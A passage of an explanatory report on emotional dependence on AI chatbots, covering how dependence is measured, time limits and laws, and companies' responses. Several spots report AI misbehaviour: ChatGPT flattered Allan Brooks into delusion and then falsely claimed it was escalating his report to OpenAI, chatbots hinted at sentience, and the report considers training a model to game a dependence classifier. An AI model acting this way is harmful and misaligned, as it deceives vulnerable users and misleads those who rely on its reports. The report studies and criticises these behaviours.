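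Reddit posts are a bad guide to how common emotional use is. Chatterji and colleagues criticise an earlier estimate that therapy and companionship are the most common use of generative AI, because it relied on Reddit, Quora and online articles. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated.

But the 1.9% figure can miss emotional use because each message gets only one topic. A lonely person's "good morning" to ChatGPT counts under greetings and chitchat, and someone's tenth question about whether a mole is cancer probably counts under health. Message counts also don't show how much each message matters. Dai and colleagues argue that the gap between the two figures is some evidence of how strongly emotional use affects people. This seems right, since distress when a model disappears is one of the more direct signs of dependence. But neither figure estimates how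 many users are dependent, so neither should replace 0.15% in the calculation above.

### What each signal costs in privacy

A company can measure how long people use a chatbot without reading their messages. Timestamps can still reveal private details, such as someone being awake at 4 a.m. every night last week, but not the reason. Detecting dependence requires a person or a machine to process what users wrote, often about things they have told nobody else.

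Dai and colleagues found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy mentioned privacy concerns about twice as often as the average post, while posts about companionship rarely mentioned them.

Researchers can reduce the intrusion. For Chatterji and colleagues' study, one language model removed personal details from messages, another labelled the messages by topic, and the researchers saw only the labels. When they compared users' occupations, an outside partner hid any group of fewer than 100 people, so it would have counted 99 anaesthesiologists under a broader category such as medical professionals.

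These protections work because the researchers were studying groups. Errors also matter less for groups, because an analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them. In the example above, the classifier flags 1.1185% of users. Subtracting the 1% false alarm rate and dividing by 0.79 (the difference between 80% and 1%) gives the true share of dependent users, 0.15%. The company could therefore learn how many users are dependent even though nine in ten flags are wrong.

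The correction is sensitive to small errors when the problem is rare. If the real false alarm rate were 0.9% and the company believed it was 1%, it would estimate that only 0.02% of users were dependent. Estimates of change over time are more reliable, provided the error rate stays the same.

Researchers can also detect changes from public posts, without reading private chats. Dai and colleagues show that their monitoring method could have detected the rise in emotional engagement with ChatGPT by October 2024, months before the problem became widely known.

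None of this corrects the label on one person's account. To help the student, the company would have to connect the label to him, keep it long enough to act and accept that it may be wrong. Phang and colleagues stored labels without the conversations, but attached them to internal user identifiers so that they could follow people over time. That is a modest risk in research, but if the company used the same records to decide who gets a warning, a false label could stay attached to someone who might never know it existed.

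If the company filtered by time first, it would not run a classifier over the chats of nine-tenths of users. This would give those users more privacy, but the company would miss more of the light users who need help.

### What if the measure becomes a target?

A measure may stop working once a company rewards its staff for improving it. If the target were fewer heavy users, a product team could meet it by shortening the programmer's coding sessions. The student's fifteen minutes would already count as a success. Some people might also move their use elsewhere, where the company wouldn't count it.

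A target for reducing dependence could fail less visibly. A company could narrow its definition of dependence, or train the model to steer people away from saying they feel attached. It could also have the chatbot mention friends and family in every reply, which might pass a classifier's check without persuading the student to believe his sister. In each case the reported rate would fall, even if just as many users were dependent as before.

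Companies also have other goals, which may conflict with reducing dependence. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* notes that OpenAI will be trying to reduce emotional dependence among some distressed users while making people rely more on its products overall. Its author discloses having a partner at Anthropic.

Trying to please users could have a similar effect. When Chatterji and colleagues looked for signs of satisfaction in people's next messages, the category that includes personal reflection, small talk and role-play had more than seven good interactions for each bad one, the highest ratio of any category, compared with 2.7 for technical help. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies for use in training a chatbot. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher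 score to the reply with more disempowerment potential.

A company could guard against this by keeping a second measure that it doesn't train its models on or use to set bonuses. For example, it could regularly survey a random sample of users on who else they talk to about their problems, and check whether the answers improve when the classifier's numbers do.

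## Do time limits reduce heavy use or push it out of sight?

Companies and lawmakers usually respond to heavy use with a reminder that the user can dismiss. Research on gambling and social media suggests that such reminders barely change how long people stay. Stricter limits do more, but some children got around China's limits on online games by using an adult's account. Critics worry that limits could teach dependent people to hide their use from anyone who might help. There is decent evidence that people hide use they expect others to judge, but very little that hiding makes them more dependent.

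### What the measures require

ChatGPT has shown break reminders since August 2025. The pop-up pictured in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) tells users that they've been chatting a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI didn't say how long a session must last to trigger it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent reminders for teenagers. A month later, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for them. It covers users who say they are 13 to 17 and anyone OpenAI's system estimates is under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that the reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within three hours. Parents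 with a linked account can also set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, but OpenAI's help page lists these as off by default.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day at first, and then to less. The ban depended only on age, so it applied equally to a fifteen-year-old who chatted for ten minutes a week and one who chatted all evening.

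California's first law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026, as Feinstein and Floyd explain in *SB 243*. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), as enacted, operators must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it wouldn't cover a dedicated coding tool like the programmer's.

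A second law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), will go beyond reminders. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it will impose time limits on minors and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. It also amends the section that contains the three-hour rule. OpenAI supported the bill, and an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119* (2026), records that an earlier version passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0. The governor signed it on 10 September. Ordinary California statutes passed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027 at the earliest, so the new limits weren't yet in force in December 2026.

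New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers adults as well. At the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours after that, operators must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. The law doesn't require operators to suggest a break.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for comment that would require providers of human-like AI services to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. Providers would also have to watch for signs of excessive dependence and remind users with those signs that they are talking to an AI.

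| Measure | Trigger | Who is covered | What happens | Can the user carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reminders | A long session | All users | Suggestion to take a break | Yes |
| ChatGPT for Teens reminders | 90 minutes within three hours | People who say they are, or seem to be, under 18 | Suggestion to take a break | Yes |
| ChatGPT quiet hours | Times the family chooses | Teenagers with linked accounts | ChatGPT is unavailable | No |
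| Character.AI, from November 2025 | Age | Under-18s | No open-ended chat | No |
| California's SB 243, as enacted | Every three hours | Known minors on companion chatbots | Reminder to take a break and that the bot isn't human | Yes |
| New York's companion law | The start, then every three hours | All users of AI companions | Statement that the bot isn't human | Yes |
| China's 2025 draft | Two hours of continuous use | All users of human-like services | Suggestion to pause | Yes |

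The student stops after fifteen minutes, so he would never see any of the reminders to take a break. OpenAI's August 2025 post treats daily return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and by that measure his thirty nights a month would be a success. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* criticizes the three-hour rules on similar grounds, because feeling dependent was more closely associated with frequency of use than with session length. The researchers suggest that lawmakers consider frequency too, though they don't think their results are enough to justify changing the law.

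Heavy users can also avoid the triggers without trying. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for 29 minutes of every hour would total nearly eight hours over a 16-hour waking day. She would never reach the 90-minute threshold, because she would use it for only 87 minutes in any three-hour period.

### Do people stop when a reminder appears?

OpenAI has published little that would show whether time limits reduce heavy use or push it out of sight. Its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, the company's most detailed account of its mental health work that year, reports large improvements in the model's replies. The post mentions break reminders but gives no results for them, and neither do the two 2026 posts about teenagers.

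From July 2027, California's law will require chatbot operators to report to the state how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for suicidal thoughts. The reports may include only this information, so they won't show how many minors saw a break reminder or what they did next.

Time limits have been tested on other products. In 2023, TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could extend by entering a passcode. NPR reported in 2024, from court documents in a case brought by Kentucky, that in TikTok's own tests use dropped from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Most of these teenagers were presumably exceeding the limit.

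In a 2014 paper, Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths studied a pop-up message that a gambling website showed to people who had played 1,000 slot machine games in a row. They compared 400,000 sessions from before the website introduced the message with 400,000 from afterwards. About 4,200 sessions in each period reached 1,000 games. Of those, five ended at that point before the change and 45 did afterwards. The message therefore made people nine times as likely to stop, but about 99% of them kept playing.

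People chatting might respond better to reminders than people gambling, because a conversation has natural pauses. They might also respond worse if they are upset and the reminder interrupts them while they are explaining why. But these results give little reason to expect a dismissible pop-up to change heavy use much. Dismissing it takes the programmer about a second each time, so it is worth tolerating even if it rarely works.

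### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

New York and California require operators to remind some users that they are talking to a machine. These reminders might help someone who has started to believe otherwise. Chatbots often claimed or hinted at sentience in the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues analysed, and a reminder would at least contradict them.

Most people who use a companion app already know they are talking to a machine. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the communication researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders of this could hurt some users. Someone who talks to a chatbot because they have nobody else may find it painful to be told again that it isn't a person. The reminders could also encourage people to confide more, since part of a machine's appeal is that it won't judge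 them or gossip.

Laestadius, Campos-Castillo and colleagues had earlier studied 582 Reddit posts about the companion app Replika, in *Too human and not human enough* (2022). Some users became distressed when the companion acted as though it had needs of its own, and others when it gave a cold or nonsensical reply to something important. The second reaction is some evidence for their argument, because it shows that a sudden reminder that the companion is a machine can hurt. But such a reply is a much harsher reminder than a line of text at the top of the screen. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* also cites evidence that chatbots' abrupt refusals can cause distress.

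Cheng and colleagues found that knowing advice comes from an AI may not weaken its influence either. So the case for these notices is fairly weak for users who already know they are talking to an AI. A notice every three hours could be slightly unkind to the housebound woman without helping her.

### Curfews for online games

Games are the best precedent for stricter limits, because two countries have imposed them by law. From November 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi et al., 2018) used annual surveys to compare adolescents covered by the law with others who weren't. It found a small, temporary reduction in internet use and concluded that the law had no practical effect on that use.

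Children could easily get around South Korea's curfew by logging in with a parent's identity number or playing on a phone, since the law exempted most mobile games. The law also affected children who weren't playing at night. In 2021, Microsoft moved Minecraft players in the country to an account system that only adults could use for the game. The government dropped the curfew at the start of 2022 and kept a system that lets families choose their own hours.

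China's rules were much stricter. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days, with none between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players have to register with their real identities, so companies can tell which accounts belong to children.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues tested the effect of China's 2019 playtime rules in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023). They used records of more than 7 billion hours of play from games that used software from the company Unity. They counted an account as a heavy player if it was active for more than four hours a day, six days a week. After the rules came in, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in any given week. The researchers had decided in advance that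 a change this small wouldn't matter in practice. They found a similar result for the 2021 rules.

This is better evidence than a survey, but it is seriously limited because the records didn't include ages, so the researchers couldn't separate children from adults. Suppose children had been a tenth of the heavy players and all of them stopped. If heavy play among adults rose by 27% over the same period, the total would still have risen by 14%. The study gives good reason to doubt that the rules reduced heavy gaming in China as a whole, but it can't show that they failed among children.

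Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time people spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. These figures may overstate the drop in children's play, because Tencent could count a child's playing time only if the child used a child's account. That same month, Reuters reported that Tencent had acted against more than 20 services that sold or rented accounts, after reports that children could rent one for two hours for 33 yuan, or about $5.

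So some of the fall was real and some of it came from children playing on adults' accounts, and nobody outside the company can say how much of each. Renting an account costs money and borrowing a grandfather's takes some nerve, so children who didn't care much about games would have given up first, and the keenest would have been the most likely to find a way round the limits. If so, the limits were least effective for the heaviest players, who were the reason for introducing them.

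Time limits may be easier to evade with chatbots than with games, because a teenager who loses access to one chatbot can open another for free, without renting an account. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 sites in their trial, which gives some idea of how many substitutes there are. But someone attached to a particular companion may not want a substitute that has none of its memories.

### How a limit could deepen dependence

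The concealment argument goes beyond evasion, because it predicts that a limit could leave a dependent person worse off than no limit at all. Suppose a sixteen-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every night, and his mother and his therapist both know. The provider then introduces a cap of one hour. The argument has five steps:

1. The cap tells him that his habit is shameful.
2. He hides the habit, or moves it to another account, another service or a model that runs on his own computer.
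3. The provider records fewer hours, although he chats as much as before.
4. His mother and his therapist, who sometimes disagreed with the chatbot, no longer hear about the conversations.
5. With nobody to contradict the chatbot, he comes to depend on it more.

There is only weak evidence that time limits add to the stigma faced by people who use AI companions. That stigma came from other people and existed before most of the limits described above. *"My Boyfriend is AI"* (2025), a study of a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members, found that people there defended each other against it and supported one another's relationships with chatbots. A pop-up that reads "just checking in" is unlikely to make anyone feel accused, though a ban might. A rule that applies to everybody could even feel less personal than a parent's worry.

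A related idea is that forbidding something makes it more attractive. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* asked 290 young adults whether they used chatbots because someone had told them not to. At least half of those who felt dependent gave the lowest possible answer, as did at least half of the others. The answers correlated only weakly with feeling dependent (0.11).

The best-supported step is that people hide their use or move it elsewhere. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll asked people to imagine using either an AI tool or a non-AI tool at work. Those who imagined using the AI tool expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell their manager about it. Further experiments showed that people do judge workers who use AI more harshly. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of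 Melbourne and KPMG, more than half of employees who used AI said they had hidden it.

Workers may hide AI use because they want credit for the work or fear that their employer will replace them, reasons a lonely teenager doesn't have. Still, the experiment by Reif and colleagues assigned people at random, so it is good evidence that expecting judgment makes people less open. The Chinese rental market shows that some people will pay to get round a limit. Neither result shows how many chatbot users would hide their use or get round a limit.

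If people move to other apps, a provider's figures will exaggerate how much a limit reduces use. Imagine 1,000 teenagers who each chat for two hours a day, and a cap that cuts this to one hour on the provider's servers. If they spend half of the lost hour on another app, each teenager's use falls by 30 minutes a day, but the provider records a fall of 60. Limits would only push use out of sight, with no reduction, if the whole hour moved. The evidence from games makes partial movement likely, but it doesn't establish that all the hours move, which would be surprising.

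Moving to avoid time limits also removes other protections. A teenager who persuades ChatGPT that she is an adult escapes the break reminders, but she also loses the stricter rules on romantic language and the notice to her parents if she seems to be in danger. If she runs a model on her own computer, no company can notice that she is in danger. OpenAI tries to stop teenagers from passing as adults by estimating users' ages, whatever birthdate they give. California's new law, which combines time limits with alerts to parents, could make the loss of protection worse if the limits drive teenagers away from services that would alert their parents.

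Use that is hidden from a provider may still be visible to family. A boy who borrows his mother's account may have asked her for it, and many parents in South Korea and China presumably knew whose identity their child was using. In such cases the company can't see the habit, but the parent, who is best placed to counter what the chatbot says, still can.

The best direct evidence on hiding use from relatives is one item in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, about whether people hide the extent of their chatbot use from family, friends or therapists. Agreement correlated with feeling dependent at 0.23, much more weakly than frequency of use did. Both people who felt dependent and everyone else typically gave the lowest answer on the scale.

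The study lists this result as non-significant, which could mislead because its test required a large difference between the two groups as well as a reliable correlation. If there were no link, a correlation of 0.23 among 290 people would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 surveys. So there probably is a link, but it's weak, and most people who feel dependent don't say they hide anything. Some who do hide their use may not have admitted it, although the questionnaire was anonymous.

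The last step, deeper dependence, rests almost entirely on reasoning. The woman above is 89% sure about her manager because she gives a flattering chatbot as much weight as three friends. If she also tells two real friends and both disagree, her confidence should fall to 67%, but it stays at 89% if she keeps the conversations secret. Secrecy therefore preserves a false belief, provided she would have listened to her friends.

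However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy affected people with weak social ties no more than others. Their participants weren't hiding anything, so this isn't a direct test, but the argument would lead you to expect the opposite. A person might also hide a habit for a while, get tired of the effort and stop.

Not everyone at one step goes on to the next. If half did each time, only about 3% of the people a limit affected would end up more dependent. That might be acceptable if the limit helped many others sleep, but not if the 3% were mostly people like the sixteen-year-old and the rest had never been in trouble.

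### People who want limits

Many people try to cut down on their own, whereas the argument assumes that someone else imposes the limit. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* sorted posts from two Reddit communities about AI risks and chatbot addiction by their main theme. About 13% (153 posts) concerned relapse, recovery and support, and another 6% (72 posts) concerned coping strategies and self-help. These shares are a poor guide to users in general, but they show that some people would welcome help.

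One of the posts also complicates the first step of the concealment argument, because shame led its writer to confess to strangers and try to recover, at least for the moment. The writer had depended on an AI for about a year while isolated from other people, until the chatbot produced something so disturbing that they felt intense guilt and shame. They described this as a possible turning point and wanted to stop.

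Self-set limits have a better record than imposed ones. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 Americans and gave some of them an app for setting daily limits on their own phone use. Over 12 weeks, people with the app used social media and other tempting apps about 16% less than people without it. In a smaller study, *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), 280 people used an app that made them wait briefly when they opened something distracting, then asked whether they still wanted to open it. They gave up on 36% of their attempts to open these apps.

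This result is very different from the gambling website's 1%. The people in the second study had installed the app because they wanted to change, and the study had no comparison group, so the gap partly reflects who took part. But timing may matter too, because it's probably easier to decide not to start a conversation than to leave in the middle of one. A prompt on opening would also reach the student, who would never see a three-hour reminder.

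Claude already has two optional settings like this, both in beta, which Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes. Users can ask for a reminder after a chosen amount of time in a day, or choose hours when Claude will remind them, as they open it, that they had set the time aside. They can continue past either reminder. Because users choose the limits themselves, nobody else is judging their use and there's no rule to evade. But a person who sees nothing wrong with their use won't turn the settings on. The student thinks of his nightly question as reassurance, and may well see no reason to limit fifteen minutes.

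### Is hiding a symptom?

Dependence itself might lead people to hide their chatbot use, whether or not anyone sets a limit. People with drinking problems likewise hide bottles in countries where alcohol is legal and cheap. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale reflects this view, since hiding use raises a person's score.

The timing of *Always Want to Use it for Everything* gives this view some support. The researchers collected the young adults' answers between June and August 2025. ChatGPT's break reminders arrived only in August, and the New York and California laws came later, so any hiding the young adults reported was mostly not a response to those measures. They may have been responding to other kinds of limits, such as their parents' disapproval or university rules against AI.

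The scale makes time limits harder to evaluate. In the version that Suh and colleagues used, hiding is one of ten items, each scored from 1 to 5. If a limit led someone to go from strongly disagreeing with that item to strongly agreeing, their average score would rise by 0.4 even if nothing else in their life had changed. Participants in that study averaged only 1.62, so that increase would look like a substantial deterioration. An evaluation should report the hiding item separately from the rest of the score.

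None of these studies follows the same chatbot users through all five steps. A trial could do so by randomly assigning heavy users to no limit, a dismissible reminder, a fixed cap or a cap they choose themselves. Researchers would need to record use on participants' phones and computers as well as on the provider's servers, so they could see whether participants moved to other services. With a participant's permission, they could also ask a relative how much the participant uses chatbots and what they discuss with them. They would measure dependence before the limit and for at least six months afterwards, partly by observing how participants react when the model disagrees with them.

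If the concealment argument is right, the fixed cap should widen the gap between the provider's records and actual use, make relatives' guesses less accurate, and then raise dependence among the people who hid their use. If hiding is only a symptom, people who were already dependent should hide about as much in every group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in dependence between two groups would require about 400 people per group, or 1,600 across all four. The main difficulty is that people who agree to have their devices monitored are probably not the ones most inclined to hide their use.

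Researchers could use California's new limits as a cheaper but rougher test. They could survey teenagers there and in other states before and after the limits begin, asking about every chatbot they use and whether their parents know they use it. The comparison would work only if companies apply the limits in California alone, and some may find it simpler to apply them everywhere.

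## How do AI companies respond to dependence, and does it help?

A company that looks for dependence can change what its chatbot says, rather than only interrupting the conversation with a timer. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it trained ChatGPT to encourage other relationships if a user seems to rely on it emotionally. The company reports that ChatGPT's replies improved greatly, but it's much less clear whether users are better off. When OpenAI abruptly removed a model that some people were attached to, many of them reacted with something like grief.

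### Training ChatGPT to encourage other relationships

OpenAI began with its taxonomy of emotional reliance, which outside mental health experts reviewed. Clinicians wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts and rated the replies of different models. OpenAI then trained the model further and compared how well its replies fit the taxonomy before and after that training.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question is probably the most useful part, because the answer might show whether the user is isolated or has just had a bad evening.

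The model responds to the current conversation, so nobody has to label the user's account. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT also switches automatically to a more suitable model when part of a conversation shows signs of acute distress.

OpenAI reported three results for emotional reliance.

| What OpenAI tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in recent real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of the guidelines |
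| Replies to over 1,000 difficult conversations, scored automatically | The previous GPT-5 | 97% followed the guidelines, up from 50% |
| 507 replies to difficult conversations, judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

The 80% reduction is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rate. The share of poor replies could have fallen from 50% to 10%, or from 5% to 1%.

In the automatic test, failures fell from 50 in 100 to 3 in 100, a drop of 94%. OpenAI picked those conversations because models tend to get them wrong, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. The clinicians saw a smaller improvement, but they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. The clinicians' figure is probably a better guide to quality, because the automatic scores measure how well replies follow the guidelines OpenAI trained the model on,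 and a model could get very good at that without clinicians liking its replies much more.

All three results are about ChatGPT's replies. Suppose the student's chatbot now tells him every night that he seems like a decent person, but that his sister could judge that much better. Each reply might pass, whether he then rings his sister or takes in only the first half of the sentence, feels better and comes back the next night.

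OpenAI has also made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card, a safety document, describes one such test, in which language models check replies for content that OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment forbid. This should make it easier to notice if a later model gets worse, but this test too measures the model's replies rather than users' dependence.

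### What the companies' rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, includes a section called "Respect real-world ties", added in October 2025. The section has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor outside developers can switch it off. This is a strong commitment, because OpenAI prefers to make rules into defaults that people can change where it can, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

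The section bars the model from any relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for human ones. If someone says they're lonely tonight, the model should offer to talk, but it shouldn't say it wishes it could hold them. If someone has romantic feelings for it, it can tell them this is fine as long as they aren't withdrawing from people and things that matter to them. If someone asks whether to leave their boyfriend, it should help them think it through instead of telling them yes.

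In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One of them is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model also shouldn't tell people what they want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the rules.

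The revised Spec also discusses paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against models that aim only for the user's immediate approval and models that privately decide what the user "really" wants. In OpenAI's example, the model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it mustn't treat that guess as a decision the user has already made.

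Anthropic judges reliance on Claude by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude's Constitution says that Claude can give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of support. It also says that Claude should not flatter people or try to make them use or rely on Claude more.

OpenAI and Anthropic would agree about most people. Both would let the programmer hand over as much code as she likes and the housebound woman have her evening chats. They differ more in how they would decide a case like the student's. OpenAI's 2025 rule is about harm to human relationships, and he still sees his sister and friends. One of OpenAI's own examples of a good answer to someone seeking reassurance, about whether it's OK to celebrate Independence Day, is "Absolutely!" followed by some encouragement. Anthropic's standard depends mainly on whether he would be happy with the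 habit if he saw it clearly. That seems closer to the problem with his habit, but it is harder for a model to judge.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The student is a difficult case because reassurance that is harmless once may be harmful the thirtieth time. The revised Spec has new guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand what people want, which might help here because a chatbot that remembered last night's question could mention it.

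### Does it help users to hear less of what they want?

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who discussed their problems with a neutral chatbot ended up slightly more satisfied with their social lives than those who used a sycophantic one. This improvement required only leaving out the validating language, without turning anyone away or suggesting that they had a problem.

Telling people that they are seeking reassurance may not be enough to make them stop. Sharma and colleagues found users who asked Claude the same question over and over. Many agreed when Claude pointed this out, but then asked again. Anyone who heeded Claude and stopped after the second question wouldn't have been in that group, so its comments may have worked on people the researchers didn't see.

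It might help more if people went to someone else, as some did during the two-week break from AI that Zhao and colleagues tested. The groups differed in loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations at the end of the break and by 0.16 two weeks after everyone could use AI again. But Zhao and colleagues paid people and blocked the websites, which is far more pressure than a chatbot applies by asking "have you asked your sister?" The participants also mostly used AI for practical tasks, so they may have found it easier to ask someone else than the student would.

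OpenAI could learn more from its own updates by choosing at random which users get a new version first, since it releases many of them gradually. A month later, it could ask both groups who they had talked to about their problems. The survey would need to be large, because only about 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment. A random sample of 100,000 users from each group would include about 150 such users per group.

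### Losing GPT-4o

OpenAI unintentionally tested how attached users react to losing a model when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared the August launch with an earlier change to the companion app Replika. In February 2023, Replika's owner removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The change also affected adults outside Italy, some of whom experienced it as romantic rejection. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the two updates.

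| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The company removed erotic role-play | GPT-5 replaced a warmer model |
| Notice | The change was sudden | OpenAI advertised the launch |
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Share of posts about attachment-related loss that mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Some of the negative posts would have come from customers annoyed at losing a feature. But expressions of sadness and anger about loss also rose, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had turned into someone else. This fits what Dai and colleagues found in complaints about GPT-5 that week.

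The mental health figures are harder to interpret. The researchers looked for words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", which don't establish a diagnosis, and people who post about their chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for subscribers early in the 30 days after the launch, so the ChatGPT figures don't measure how people would have reacted to losing it permanently. The February 2026 retirement would be a better test of that reaction and of whether two weeks' notice makes the loss easier.

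De Freitas says attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security, and he doesn't think it is a problem in itself. He worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next. On this view, OpenAI was partly to blame for the grief in August 2025 because it removed the model so suddenly, and that grief would have been a bad outcome even for people whose attachment had done them only good.

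The episode also shows a problem with trying to reduce dependence by changing the model. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor, which is roughly what many critics had asked for. The people most upset by the change were probably the ones it was supposed to help. They might do better in the long run, since a less flattering model gives them less reason to prefer it to their friends, but an overnight change is hard on them.

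### Paternalism and bad timing

Most people who confide in a chatbot are competent adults. Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. If one of them would rather talk to a chatbot than to her neighbours, it isn't obvious why a software company should try to change her mind. The housebound woman might be hurt to hear that she deserves connection with other people, because she already knows that and can't leave the house.

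This is a strong argument against refusing to keep someone company, but a much weaker one against asking who else knows about her problem. A friend who heard about the same problem every night would eventually ask that, and few people would call it paternalistic. If the woman answered that nobody else knew, a good chatbot would stop suggesting that she talk to other people, or help her find an online group or a visiting service if she wanted one.

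The timing of a suggestion to seek support elsewhere also matters. Someone who has finally described the worst thing that ever happened to them might take "have you considered talking to a friend?" as a sign that even the chatbot doesn't want to listen. OpenAI seems aware of this, since its 2025 rules say that the model should never change the subject or quit when a user is talking about their mental health. One of its examples of a bad reply to a suicidal user opens by saying that the model isn't a therapist and the user should find one. A better reply helps with the immediate problem first and waits until the person is calmer to ask about other people they could talk to.

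Many users who get such a reply won't be dependent. In the earlier example, about eight of every nine users the classifier flagged weren't. Telling those eight that they rely too much on a chatbot would insult them, but asking who else they had talked to would hardly bother them and would help some of them. If the woman who suspects her manager answers that two friends disagreed with her, the chatbot can ask what they said and give their disagreement some weight.

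### Learning what not to say

Users can hide their dependence as well as their hours. If a user always gets a short speech about friendship after typing "I like you more than real people", they will probably stop typing it. This is easier than getting around a time limit, which requires a second account. The company would then see fewer signs of attachment and might conclude that its training had worked.

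More people will probably do this if the speech is unpleasant. If the chatbot stays friendly and asks a sensible question, users have little to avoid. A habit such as asking the same thing every night is also harder to disguise than a phrase, because disguising it would mean giving up the answer the user came for.

Companies can avoid much of the problem by monitoring the chatbot instead of the user. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain pi and ended up convinced for weeks that he had to save the world. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts, which run to over a million words. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. According to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, Adler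 calculated that over 80% of those messages should have been flagged for things like excessive validation and unwavering agreement.

A company with those results could have moved Brooks to a different model or started a new conversation without judging his state of mind, because its own product was plainly misbehaving. Instead, when Brooks worked out what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, the chatbot falsely told him that it was escalating the matter inside OpenAI.

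Making a model less sycophantic for everyone helps more people, because nobody has to be flagged and users have nothing to hide. The student would get a more honest answer without telling anyone he had a problem. The change also protects people who aren't dependent, such as the participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues who became less willing to apologise after one chat. But it wouldn't do much for someone who is attached to the chatbot for its company and doesn't care whether it agrees with them.

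### Can a company afford it?

In November 2025, about two weeks after announcing its work on emotional reliance, OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational. A spokesperson told Axios that people often confuse warmth with sycophancy, and that OpenAI can train the two separately, so a friendlier model needn't be more agreeable or less accurate. This is plausible, since a good doctor can be kind while giving bad news. But training them separately only addresses the worry about false beliefs. People can also get attached to a chatbot because it is kind to them, as Kirk and colleagues' experiment with relationship-seeking models suggests.

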